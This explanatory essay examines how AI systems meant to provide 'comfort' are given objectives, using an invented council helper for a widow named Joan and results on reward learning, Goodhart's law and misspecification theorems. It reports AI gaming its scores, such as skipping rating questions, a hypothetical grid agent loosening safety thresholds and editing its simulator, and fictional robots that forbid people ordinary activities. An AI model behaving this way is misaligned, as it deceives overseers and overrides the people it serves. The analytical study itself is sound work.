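# Designing objectives for AI systems meant to serve human flourishing

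## From the words "provide comfort" to an objective a machine can pursue

People now ask AI systems to look after other people, for example by keeping an older man company in the evenings, helping a student through a bad term, or answering a helpline at night. They state the aims in ordinary words such as "comfort", "support" or "flourishing" (which means that the parts of a person's life, and the setting they live in, are going well). Software cannot act on such words directly. It needs a way to rank possible actions, and somebody has to supply that ranking, deliberately or by default. Supplying one that matches what people meant is a central problem of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values.

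The problem is older than chatbots. *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, a column in Quanta Magazine, describes an old Lisp computer on which a programmer could type DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", after an error, and the machine would try to work out the right command. It succeeded surprisingly often. The column also describes a man who wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture. He connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised collisions of the front bumper, and the vacuum cleaner started driving backwards.

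### One helper for a whole city

In an invented case, a city council gives an AI helper to every household that wants one, serving some 400,000 residents. The helper talks, books appointments, orders groceries and can turn up the heating in council flats. It will run for ten years, and its standing instruction is "provide comfort". One resident, Joan, is 78 and has a bad hip. Her husband died in the spring, and her sister lives across town.

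In AI, a policy is a system's rule for what to do in each situation, such as when Joan rings the helper at three in the morning or has not spoken for a week. An objective function is a rule that scores outcomes or actions, and designers build or train a system to make that score as high as possible. The council would like to score Joan's comfort directly but has no way to measure it, so it uses a proxy, a measurable stand-in. Every evening at nine, the helper asks each resident how comfortable they feel, from 0 to 10, and the average answer is the helper's score.

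Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, have a notation that keeps these pieces apart. Write $\rho(o \mid \pi)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ leads to outcome $o$, $\hat r(o)$ for the proxy's score of that outcome, and $r^*(o)$ for how much the designer really values it. A very capable system picks the policy that makes

$$\sum_o \rho(o \mid \pi)\,\hat r(o)$$

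as large as possible, while what the council gets is

$$\sum_o \rho(o \mid \pi)\, r^*(o).$$

The two sums can rise together for a long time. Nothing in the notation guarantees that they will.

How far apart they drift may depend on optimisation pressure, meaning how hard and how widely the system searches for actions that raise its score. Marklund and colleagues represent this pressure by a number, $\lambda$, which sets the weight of the expected proxy score relative to a penalty for departing from baseline behaviour. The helper behaves much as it did when installed if $\lambda$ is near zero, but if $\lambda$ is very large, it adopts any habit that raises the nine o'clock average, even by a hundredth of a point.

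### Where the objective comes from

The most direct method is to write the score in code. For the helper, that might be the average evening rating minus a small deduction for complaints. Anyone can read and check such a rule, but training holds the system only to the rule, not to anything the designer left unwritten. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it. In a boat-racing game, designers added rewards for hitting green blocks along the course. The boat circled, hitting the same blocks repeatedly, and never finished the race.

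Comfort is easier to recognise than to define, and developers rely on this when they learn the score from people's comparisons, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes the method as a loop. Developers collect people's comparisons of the system's recent behaviour, fit a reward model to them, train the system to score well on the reward model, and repeat. The reward model learns to predict which output people would prefer, and its prediction serves as the score.

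The fitting usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which turns a difference between two scores into the probability of winning a comparison. In the form that *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives, with $x$ for the resident's message and $A$ and $B$ for two possible replies,

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

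Suppose Joan writes that she cannot face the evening. Reply A soothes her and tells her she need not do anything tonight. Reply B offers to ring her sister. Developers show the pair to raters 1,000 times, and they prefer A 750 times. The best-fitting scores make $\sigma$ of the gap between them equal 0.75, so the gap is $\ln(0.75/0.25) = \ln 3$, or about 1.10. If they had preferred A 900 times, the gap would be $\ln 9$, or about 2.20.

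*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the likelihood depends only on differences in reward, so comparisons reveal only relative rewards. In Joan's case, scores of 1.10 and 0 fit the data exactly as well as 101.10 and 100. The reward model therefore has no zero point separating replies that do her good from replies that do her harm, and it ranks A above B even if both are bad for her. The formula also assumes that one number per reply is enough and that preferences are transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

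Raters make their judgements under instructions, in a particular culture and often in a hurry, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) emphasises, and they may reward a confident answer that is wrong. Krakovna and colleagues give a physical example in which a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback to grasp an object, learned to hover between the object and the camera so that the evaluator thought it had succeeded. For the helper, the more likely problem is that raters compare how two replies feel within a minute of reading them, so the data include nothing about how Joan's next year goes.

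Developers can also write down a set of principles, called a constitution, and derive the reward from it. Marklund and colleagues give principles of helpful, harmless and honest behaviour as an example. The council's version might include "ease distress, but do not make residents dependent on you". This covers something the evening rating misses, but a person or another model still has to decide what counts as dependence.

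Last, an operator can state the aim at deployment, in an instruction such as "provide comfort" that the system receives before it interacts with a user. The instruction's effect depends on the habits the system acquired in earlier training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) found that telling a model not to exploit particular features of its task substantially reduced such behaviour but did not eliminate it. A real helper would probably get its objective from all four sources at once, so no single document would fully describe what it pursues.

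### Five steps from a vague word to a rule for everyone

The council starts by picking one of the many meanings of comfort, usually without noticing. Lin, Zhou and Chen (2023), in *Interventions and practices using Comfort Theory of Kolcaba to promote adults’ comfort*, report that health care researchers have not agreed on a definition. In the best-known account, the American nursing theorist Katharine Kolcaba distinguishes relief (having a specific need met), ease (calm or contentment) and transcendence (rising above troubles that nobody can remove). Each can occur in a physical, psychospiritual, environmental or sociocultural context, which makes twelve kinds of comfort. For Joan, a painkiller for her hip, confidence that the heating will not fail, her sister's visits and learning to live as a widow are each a different kind. The nurses in *Nurses’ perceptions of the integration of patient-reported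 experience measures* instead treat physical comfort (warmth, rest, privacy, lighting) as one element of care, separate from safety and pain relief. The meanings can also conflict, since an evening with her sister may upset Joan and still be what gets her through the winter.

Next, someone has to measure the chosen meaning. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) describes how a measurement model links an unobservable theoretical construct, such as socioeconomic status, to data that people can collect. According to *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021), a proxy is a special case of such a model, and harm arises where the thing measured differs from the thing named, as when an employer uses past salary to represent the quality of an employee. Comfort is hard to measure this way. Lin and colleagues describe it as transient, liable to change within as little as twenty minutes,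 and the studies they survey may measure pain, anxiety or depression alongside comfort or instead of it.

The council's nine o'clock question has some merit because it asks the person concerned. *Comfort-Promoting Interventions for the Elderly in Hospital Settings* reports Kolcaba's view that an intervention to promote comfort is good practice only if that person finds it comforting. But *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) includes content validity among its tests for a measure, meaning that the measure captures all relevant aspects of the construct. One number at one hour of the day covers perhaps two of the twelve cells. The question could do better on predictive validity, if evening ratings in the first month correlate with sleeping, eating and seeing friends. The council would then have decent evidence for its proxy, gathered before anything began optimizing for it.

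The evening average is a consequentialist objective, meaning that it scores only outcomes, however they came about. A helper that maximises it searches over everything it can do, and it could raise Joan's rating by warming her flat, but also by changing Joan herself. *Comfort Care Needs of Allogeneic Stem Cell Transplant Survivors* concludes from patients' accounts that expectations and desires influence what comfort means to them. If so, a resident who comes to expect less may report more comfort in the same cold room. Krakovna and colleagues describe the same possibility for a traffic system, which could satisfy drivers and earn a high reward either by giving good directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach.

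This requires no malice or plan. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) makes the stronger claim that most systems working with people will affect their preferences, whether or not anybody intends it. Designers then have to decide how much change is too much, and compared with what. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes measuring the distance between the preferences a person would be expected to have under the system's policy $\pi$ and under a baseline policy $\pi_0$. In Joan's case, the comparison might be with the preferences she would have developed with an ordinary telephone and her neighbours. Nobody can observe those preferences, and the measured distance depends heavily on the choice of baseline, which the proposal acknowledges varies with culture and stage of life.

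The helper can also change the reading without changing Joan. It could ask the question just after her favourite programme, or skip it on bad nights. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested for this kind of conduct. They gave models the role of a customer service agent and told them to send each customer a link for rating the conversation, then measured whether the models left the link out more often for a belligerent customer than for a friendly one. Marklund and colleagues imagine a case with higher stakes, in which a coding agent runs an electricity grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing periodic simulations. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and edits the simulator so that its code still passes.

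The fourth step is to apply the same rule to every household in the city. Suppose the city instead had 400 human visitors, each of whom misjudges what comforts people by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, independently and in a random direction. Their errors would mostly cancel, leaving the city-wide average off by about $10/\sqrt{400} = 0.5$ points. A single helper that misjudges by the same amount would be off by 10 points in every home, in the same direction, every night. A resident with a poor human visitor could also ask for a different one.

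The average of the 1,000 comparisons can also hide disagreement between groups. Suppose 750 came from people who want company at night and who picked the soothing reply nine times in ten, giving it 675 votes. The other 250 came from people who want to get their lives moving again and who picked it three times in ten, adding 75. The total is still 750, and the gap is still 1.10. Unless something in the resident's message distinguishes the two groups, a helper that always sends the higher-scoring reply will soothe everyone, including the quarter of the city who would mostly have chosen the call to a sister. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), such pooling "does not recover a neutral 'human preference'". Although nobody on the council voted for it, the resulting score can act as a hidden social welfare function, a rule that turns many people's interests into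 one ranking.

Economists and computer scientists study the shared rule under the name algorithmic monoculture. The founding result is from Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021). As *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises it, welfare can fall when many decision makers adopt the same algorithm, even if it is better than every alternative each of them has, because their errors become correlated. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) also contrasts a shared algorithm with noisy, independent evaluators. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) replies that some common objections to monoculture fail and the rest are not decisive. It finds that considerations of information favour many algorithms over one, provided the one is only as good as each of the many. The two positions are compatible because the older result shows only that welfare can fall. If the city's helper were far better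 than the average visitor, correlated errors might be acceptable, but the council would have to measure how much better it is by something other than the nine o'clock average.

Finally, people and institutions adapt. Joan notices that answering 3 brings a long chat and answering 8 brings nothing, so she answers 3. The economics survey lists incentives for strategic reporting among the known defects of pooled reward learning. Her sister hears that Joan has company and comes less often. The council sees steady ratings elsewhere in the city and closes a lunch club. The relation between ratings and comfort held up well in the first month, but it came from a city without the helper. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once someone makes it a target.

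How long such effects last may depend less on the AI than on its surroundings. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* models a freight market in which prices, capacities and ratings respond to what the AI agents do. The agents' initial consensus was as extreme as earlier theory would predict, but whether it persisted depended on the market's institutions, not on the population of models. A freight market is very different from a bereaved woman's home, but the result suggests that any analysis of the helper should include the council's own decisions, such as those about lunch clubs.

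### Three failures that can look alike

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designer did not intend. The helper that skips its question on bad nights is gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues offer the most direct evidence of gaming in systems already in use. Every frontier model they tested gamed at least some of the time in a majority of eight settings, five of which did not involve coding. They also compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning (training by trial and score, largely on problems with checkable answers), and the rate of gaming rose by between 32% and 170%. The relative rise averaged 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. The 43% figure is the relevant one for a helper like Joan's. The settings are simulations, some of them deliberately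 artificial, and the models tested, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, have since had successors.

In value misspecification, the objective leaves out or misstates something people care about, whether or not the system exploits a loophole. Suppose the helper asks its question honestly every night and Joan answers sincerely. Her evenings with it are so pleasant that she stops going out, and by the second year she has no friends left. This happens without any trick, because the council never put friendship into the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, compare such a designer to King Midas, who starved after wishing that everything he touched would turn to gold. Their example is a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement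 quality and diversity are harder, and community well-being is extremely hard. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the objective. Overall value rises at first, then falls as the system diverts limited space and attention from the attributes that the objective omits.

Goal misgeneralisation differs from the other failures because it can happen even when the training signal is perfect. The system learns a different goal, one that matches the intended goal in training but departs from it later. Suppose the council trains its helper on ten-minute practice conversations, and after each one experienced nurses correctly judge whether the resident is better off. In all of those conversations, the residents who ended up better off were also the ones who calmed down, so the helper learns to calm people. One night Joan rings, frightened by a pain in her chest, and the helper talks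 her back to sleep, which the nurses would have judged a disaster.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, produced the effect in a simple game where an agent gains a point for each apple, loses one for each collision with a monster, and can pick up shields that protect it. They trained the agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are nearly always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. It kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and so collected fewer apples, although shields had never earned it points. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved properly. The researchers also found a case in a language model. They prompted it with ten worked examples of arithmetic with exactly two unknown quantities, in which the model had to request the missing values. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it requested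 the value of 6. A helper trained in ten-minute episodes and then used for ten years faces a far larger change than either of these.

The boundaries are not always clear. Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to misspecification of the task, which for them includes the training environment, so by their definition some of the shield-collecting might be the designer's error too. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that a system can have a badly specified goal and also misgeneralise it. A workable way to tell the failures apart is to ask whether the training signal would have rewarded the act. The evening average rewards the skipped question and the lonely, pleasant evenings, but the nurses' judgement would not have rewarded what the helper did on the night of the chest pain. Closing a loophole fixes one instance of gaming, and adding friendship to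 the score fixes its omission, but neither would have helped with the chest pain, where the helper needed more varied training.

### Where people disagree

Those who accept all this still disagree about where to intervene. Marklund and colleagues argue that a designer can patch any single failure once someone has found it, but that the possible failures are too many to exclude in advance, so that no fixed objective that scores only outcomes is safe for a sufficiently capable system to pursue without limit. Others expect a capable system to understand what the council meant, much as a sensible carer would, perhaps with a constitution or a model specification to guide it. (Quanta Magazine's columnist doubts the picture behind both views, in which people insert a goal into a finished intelligence; the column suggests that the goals of a generally intelligent system would have to develop through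 a social and cultural upbringing.)

A third group thinks the proxy is too crude, and would measure flourishing properly and make that the objective. Some researchers would instead keep the objective open and have the helper continue learning it from residents, while others would limit how hard and how far the helper optimises, whatever its score. Still others object to the council having any role, because they think Joan and her neighbours should decide what comfort is, not a designer. The choice among these positions depends partly on values and partly on facts, above all on whether stronger optimisation widens the gap between measure and goal, whether comfort tonight is good for Joan next year, and what happens to a city when every home has a helper with the same objective.

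## The view that no fixed objective is safe to pursue without limit

People who hold this view object specifically to having a very capable system maximize a score that is fixed in advance and measures only outcomes. They argue that every such score leaves something out, and that a strong enough system will use up whatever is left out. On this view, a better question than the council's nine o'clock rating would also have failed, only later and in a way that was harder to foresee. The argument started in fiction and essays and now has proofs as well, though how much they establish depends on strong assumptions.

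### Machines that guard people from harm

Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* appeared in the July 1947 issue of Astounding Science Fiction. Its hero, Underhill, sells clumsy household androids in a small town. One day he finds a new shop offering better machines, called humanoids. A single brain on a distant planet controls them all, and they work under a Prime Directive, "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They do housework well, and the shop offers a free trial. One of Underhill's own salesmen takes a humanoid home and then resigns, because it has told him he no longer needs to work.

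The humanoids then start to ban ordinary activities. When Underhill runs a red light, a humanoid politely tells him that driving is too dangerous for human beings and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. He says he would rather run his own business and take care of himself. Another humanoid answers that this is impossible under the directive, since humanoids now exist to keep him safe and happy, and asks him to sign over his property. According to *Perfect Servants*, Troynovant's essay on robots in fiction, the humanoids also forbid his wife to cook because kitchens contain sharp tools and hot surfaces.

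The same calculation produces the bans on driving and cooking. Let $p$ be the chance that a person comes to harm by doing something himself, and $q$ the chance if a humanoid does it for him. Humanoids have sharper senses than people and never sleep, so $q$ is nearly always smaller. A machine whose objective includes only harm will take over whenever $q < p$, however small both numbers are. A careful drive with a one-in-ten-million risk of injury fails this test just as a drunken one does. The directive gives no weight to Underhill's pleasure in driving or his pride in supporting a family, so neither can offset the risk. He loses his business for a related reason, which is that the humanoids can provide whatever it provided, and the directive puts no value on a man's having something to run.

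A review on the blog Schlock Value, *“With Folded Hands” by Jack Williamson* (2021), finds this part of the story hard to accept, since the humanoids also stop people from opening their own doors and shaving, and would struggle to find danger in most hobbies. But if nothing counts against preventing harm, even a paintbrush that might hurt somebody once in a century has to be forbidden. The directive also includes the word "obey", but an order to permit a risk conflicts with the duty to guard, and in the story the duty to guard takes priority.

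William H. Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, reads the novelette as a reply to Isaac Asimov, whose Three Laws of Robotics had appeared in the same magazine five years earlier. Williamson kept the good will of Asimov's robots and looked at where it might lead. Even the humanoids' inventor, an old man named Sledge, meant well. He built them to stop people from destroying one another, but by the time Underhill meets him, he is trying to destroy the humanoids. He fails, they operate on his brain, and he wakes up contented. Underhill, afraid of the same treatment, tells them that he is perfectly happy, so both men would answer 10 to the council's evening question. Underhill ends the story sitting with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

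### After the first repair

A story is not evidence about machines, and the directive in this one could be fixed in an obvious way, by adding a term for liberty. Later writers who hold this view mostly discuss what would happen after that fix.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave the best-known early version of this warning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a 1960 article in *Science*. Drawing on machines that learn to play games, he imagined one that plans a war as a game for points. If the scoring does not match what the country wants, the machine may win on points while the country loses everything it cares about, including its survival. Wiener thought people had better be sure of the purpose they put into a machine if it acts too fast or too irrevocably for them to step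 in. Joan's helper acts slowly, but the harm may still be irrevocable, because friendships that lapse over two years may be gone by the time anyone at the council reads a report on them.

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, gives one reason people find it so hard to be sure that an objective leaves nothing out. He imagines a device that can bring about any outcome its owner describes. The owner's mother is trapped in a burning building, and he asks for her to be far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body out of the building. The owner could add that she must be alive, then that she must be uninjured, but each addition would expose another thing he had taken for granted. Yudkowsky concludes that what people value has no short description.

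Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value Is Fragile* (2009) argues that leaving out a single part of human value could make the future almost worthless. He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks our dislike of boredom. It would find the single best experience and replay it for ever.

This stronger claim is open to dispute. People with rather different values have governed one another for centuries, often badly, but the result has seldom been worthless. Defenders of Yudkowsky's view can answer that rulers share most of their values with the people they rule, and that no ruler has had the power to push one preference to its limit. That is a fair answer, but it implies that the danger depends on the system's power as well as on the gap in its objective.

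The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this general pattern "perverse instantiation" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 12* summarises it as an AI doing what its designers asked for in a way that they did not foresee and that turns out to be destructive. For example, an AI asked to make people smile might manipulate their facial muscles or brain chemistry instead of doing things that usually make them happy. Bostrom accepts that such a clever machine would know what its designers meant, but argues that its goal would still be to produce smiles. Designers could respond by training the AI to care about what they mean, though whether that works is disputed.

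Bostrom also argues that a modest target offers less protection than it seems to. An AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips can, after apparently making ten, still raise the probability that there really are ten by counting again, building better instruments and guarding the pile. A pure maximiser would always choose a slightly higher probability over stopping. He calls the result infrastructure profusion, in which a system turns most available resources into equipment for its goal. Similarly, the council might tell its helper only to get the average rating above 8. A helper that maximised the probability of success would then have a reason to keep making that result more certain, perhaps by discouraging residents from doing anything that might upset them.

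The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom the guide quotes, objects that such stories project the psychology of a domineering male onto intelligence. He says intelligence is only the ability to find new means to a goal and implies no wish to take over. But Bostrom's argument does not need such a wish, since the system in his examples acquires resources to help it produce smiles or paperclips. Pinker's point that a disaster requires several things to go wrong at once is stronger, because Bostrom's argument assumes a system that is extraordinarily good at achieving its goal and that nobody can correct in time.

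### A model of what the score leaves out

The essays leave it unclear whether an omission must cause harm or only might. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell made the question precise with a model in which a state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$. People care about all of them, so their utility $U(s)$ rises strictly with each one. Because resources are limited, a state is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ is a continuous function that also rises strictly with each attribute. Each attribute also has a floor $b_i$ below which it cannot fall. The designer can include only some of the attributes in a proxy utility. A robot then moves the world step by step through possible states to raise that proxy as high as possible.

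Their recommender system had four attributes whose squares could sum to at most 100, and the same arithmetic works for Joan. Her attributes are comfort, company, freedom and skill, none below zero. The limit on the squares represents the hours in her week and the attention she can give, and each further point of any one attribute uses up more of that limit than the last. Utility is the sum of all four attributes, but the council rewards only comfort.

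Joan starts at (4, 5, 5, 5), for a total of 19. The squares add up to 91, so there is some slack, and the helper uses it to raise comfort to 5. Her total rises to 20, which is the highest the limit allows. From there, more comfort has to come out of something else. If the helper draws equally on the other three, her life goes like this:

| Comfort (the score) | Each of the other three | Total |
|---|---|---|
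| 4 | 5 | 19 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 8 | 3.46 | 18.39 |
| 9 | 2.52 | 16.55 |
| 9.9 | 0.81 | 12.34 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

The score improves at every step, so it doesn't show that Joan is back where she began when comfort reaches about 7.5. The last tenth of a point of comfort reduces everything else by 2.44 points, because near the limit even a tiny gain in comfort requires giving up a lot of the rest.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 covers the end of this path. If the robot's optimisation settles at some state $s^*$, then every unmentioned attribute ends at its floor:

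$$s^*_k = b_k \quad \text{for every attribute } k \text{ outside the proxy.}$$

The proof is by contradiction. If Joan still had a little company when the helper finished, the helper could reduce it slightly, which would free some room under the limit, and use that room for more comfort. That would raise the score, so the helper could not have finished. The argument works for any proxy that omits at least one attribute, however the robot searches. It does not by itself show that anybody is worse off, since a state with one attribute at its minimum could still be better than the starting point.

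Theorem 2 adds the conditions for guaranteed loss. It requires that, for every level of utility $u$, the set of possible states at least that good is compact. Here this means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than $u$. When this holds, for any $u$, any incomplete proxy and any attribute it omits, full optimisation drives utility to $u$ or lower if the attribute's floor is low enough. Conversely, without compactness, there is a proxy and a path on which the proxy rises as far as possible while utility keeps returning to a tolerable level.

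The condition about the floor matters a great deal. In Joan's table the damage stops at 10, because she cannot have less than no company. The damage can be unlimited if the limit on squares is replaced with the rule that $e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + e^{s_3} + e^{s_4}$ may not exceed $4e^5$ and the floor is removed. The best state is again (5, 5, 5, 5), with a total of 20. If the three unrewarded attributes can fall as low as $-10$, comfort ends at about 6.4 and the total at about $-23.6$. If they can fall to $-100$, comfort still ends at about 6.4, but the total is about $-293.6$. The helper gains about 1.4 points of comfort over the best state, however far the other attributes fall.

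Whether the loss has a limit depends on whether there is a limit to how bad each part of a human life can get. There seems to be one for the loss of company or skill. Pain, fear and debt can keep getting worse for a long time, although death may limit even those. A city or a species can lose much more, because more people and a longer future are at stake, and proponents of this view are mostly concerned with losses on that scale.

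The model also assumes that every attribute competes with every other for the same limited resources. In real lives, one attribute often depends on another. If Joan can be comfortable only when she sees her sister regularly, a helper that maximises her comfort has to keep the visits going, so company never falls to its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result does not apply to this kind of dependence. Defenders of the view can reply that a capable helper will look for a substitute that uses fewer resources, such as conversation so agreeable that she stops missing the visits. Whether one exists depends on Joan. The theorems show that leaving an attribute out of the objective is ruinous under strict trade-offs, but not how closely her life fits that assumption.

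Finally, this view concerns only fixed objectives. In the same paper, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a designer who revises the proxy often enough can make steady gains if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

### How much a designer would have to say

A designer might hope to avoid the problem by adding principles, examples and comparisons until the score comes close enough. In a March 2026 paper, Marklund and colleagues ask how many bits of information that would take, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

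Marklund and colleagues first set a standard for catastrophe by considering two uninformed choices, one of a policy and one of a score to maximise. A humanoid robot whose controlling network has random, untrained settings falls over and lies there. It is following an uninformed policy, one chosen without any knowledge of the world or of the designer's wishes. The best expected value that such a policy can achieve is the contemporary value, $V_0$, which corresponds to life before the AI did anything. A superintelligent robot with complete knowledge of the world and a random score to maximise would instead do everything in its power to reach whatever states the score favoured, which might look nothing like the present world. Even the best score chosen in this uninformed way yields only the primordial value, $\bar V$, with a standard deviation of $\bar\sigma$. Marklund and colleagues suppose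 that $\bar V$ is close to zero and far below $V_0$.

Catastrophe is a technical term here for performance below a threshold, $V^\dagger$, which lies between $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ and $V_0$. It includes the end of the world, but also any expected result that is sufficiently worse than leaving things alone.

The last ingredient is attainability. For an outcome $o$, $p_{\text{att}}(o)$ is the chance that a capable agent trying to bring about exactly that outcome would succeed, averaged over the ways the world might turn out to be. If the agent's expected performance is to reach the threshold, Marklund and colleagues prove that the score must carry at least this much information about what the designer really wants:

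$$\mathbb{I}(r^*; \hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\; d_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big).$$

Here $\text{Bern}(x)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $x$, and $d_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different two such coins are. The factor in front is one divided by the highest attainability of any outcome.

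A simplified version shows where the formula comes from. Suppose each outcome is either safe or unsafe, one in a hundred is safe, and the outcomes are dealt at random into a million piles. In any particular world the agent can reach the outcomes in just one pile, and the designer has to write the score before anyone knows which pile that is. The agent will choose the top-scoring outcome in its pile. For the agent to end up safe half the time, the top-scoring outcome must be safe in about half of the piles. If the designer didn't know which outcomes were safe, the top-scoring outcome would be safe in only about one pile in a hundred. Raising a pile's chance from one in a hundred to one in two takes some information, and information about one pile doesn't help with any other, so the designer needs that much information for each of the million piles. Marklund and colleagues compare the result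 to a contingency plan, which needs another safe outcome for each case in which the earlier ones are out of reach.

The same figures fit the full formula. Take a threshold of 0.5, a baseline term $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million. The cost per pile is

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 2.33 \text{ bits},$$

and a million piles need about 2.33 million bits. That is roughly 291 kilobytes, about as much as the plain text of a short novel.

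The council could collect this much information. A resident's choice between two replies carries at most one bit, so the 1,000 comparisons it collected fall far short, but six from each of its 400,000 residents could provide up to 2.4 million bits, more than the 2.33 million required. If each choice matches the resident's real preference only three times in four, it carries at most 0.19 bits, and the council would need about 31 comparisons from each person, which is tedious but possible. On these figures, the theorem does not rule out a safe score, but it gives only a minimum, so passing it would not guarantee that the helper is safe.

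The conclusion that safety takes a prohibitive amount of information therefore depends on much more extreme figures, and the two factors behave very differently as the figures change:

| Baseline term | Attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 291 kilobytes |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1.1 megabytes |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a billion | 291 megabytes |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million billion | 291 terabytes |

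Making safe outcomes ten thousand times rarer raises the information required less than fourfold, because each bit can halve the number of candidates. Yudkowsky's point that good futures are a tiny target is therefore weaker on its own than it sounds. Making outcomes harder to attain, however, raises the information required in direct proportion.

Marklund and colleagues use the example of a coding agent that runs a company's software. They suggest that writing down a single outcome might take terabytes and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. An outcome here is a complete record of everything the agent will observe, including every line of the logs. Hardly any such record can be attained exactly, so it is reasonable to assume that attainability is very small. The terabyte figure is more doubtful, because the formula uses the number of bits needed to pick out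 some safe outcome, which may be far smaller than the number needed to write one out. If one record in a thousand were safe, ten bits would pick one out, however long the records were. The terabyte figure is right only if safe records are so rare that picking one out takes about as much information as writing it out.

### Whether one lesson can cover many cases

The proof's most questionable assumption is that the designer's values for different outcomes are statistically independent. Under this assumption, a helper that learns Joan would hate one outcome learns nothing about any other, even if the only difference is that her sister arrives at 4:05 instead of 4:00. Nobody's preferences work like this, and every practical method of training a reward model relies on values for different outcomes being related. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and offer a second theorem to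 address it.

They sort outcomes into groups called cells. Every outcome in a cell has the same value, so learning the value of one is enough to know the rest, while different cells remain independent. The bound has the same form but now uses the attainability of a cell, which is the chance that the agent can reach at least one outcome in it. This could make the bound much lower. Suppose a cell contains 1,000 versions of "her sister comes to tea this week", differing in the day and the hour, and each version is possible in one world out of a thousand, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one is possible is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63 per cent. If the figure of 2.33 bits stays the same, the bound would be 2,330 bits for single outcomes and less than four bits for cells like this one.

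Marklund and colleagues resist this by further assuming that, in a deterministic world, similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable. A cell is then no easier to reach than any one of its members, so the bound is again in the millions or billions. Joan's case shows that neither picture is quite right. If her sister has died, all 1,000 versions are impossible, as the assumption requires, but if Tuesday's bus is cancelled, only a few are, and the helper can arrange another day. A general theory would have to account for how often each kind of obstacle occurs. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to later work, and until that exists, the bound is better read as a warning about a mechanism than as an estimate of how much information a real designer would need.

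Defenders of this view have a better reply. People's preferences generalise well among familiar cases because the cases resemble one another, but a very capable system searches among outcomes that no one has met before, where its score is likely to be least reliable. The council can learn a great deal about tea on Tuesdays without learning what Joan would think of a drug that removed grief. On this reply, independence is false for ordinary life but closer to true for the strange outcomes that a strong optimiser would find. This is plausible, but it rests on judgement, and the theorem does not establish it.

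The proof also assumes that what people want is independent of what the world makes possible. People often adjust their wishes to what they can have, so this too is only approximately true, and it is hard to tell the direction of the error.

The theorem concerns an agent that knows its environment and picks the best policy for a score that depends only on outcomes, so it does not directly describe the systems now in use. Companies usually train a model, stop, and deploy it with its settings frozen. Marklund and colleagues point out that such a model is not explicitly maximising anything once it is in use, and they list the question of when frozen systems are safe as an open problem. They also exempt objectives that judge actions directly, as when developers train a system to imitate what people do. They prove that a suitably restrained agent can improve on the starting point even with a very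 uninformative score, so their argument applies only to pursuing a proxy without limit.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four processes within Goodhart's law, which is often quoted as if it described only one. The distinction helps in judging the view that no fixed objective is safe to pursue without limit, because only some of the four get disastrously worse as a system becomes more capable.

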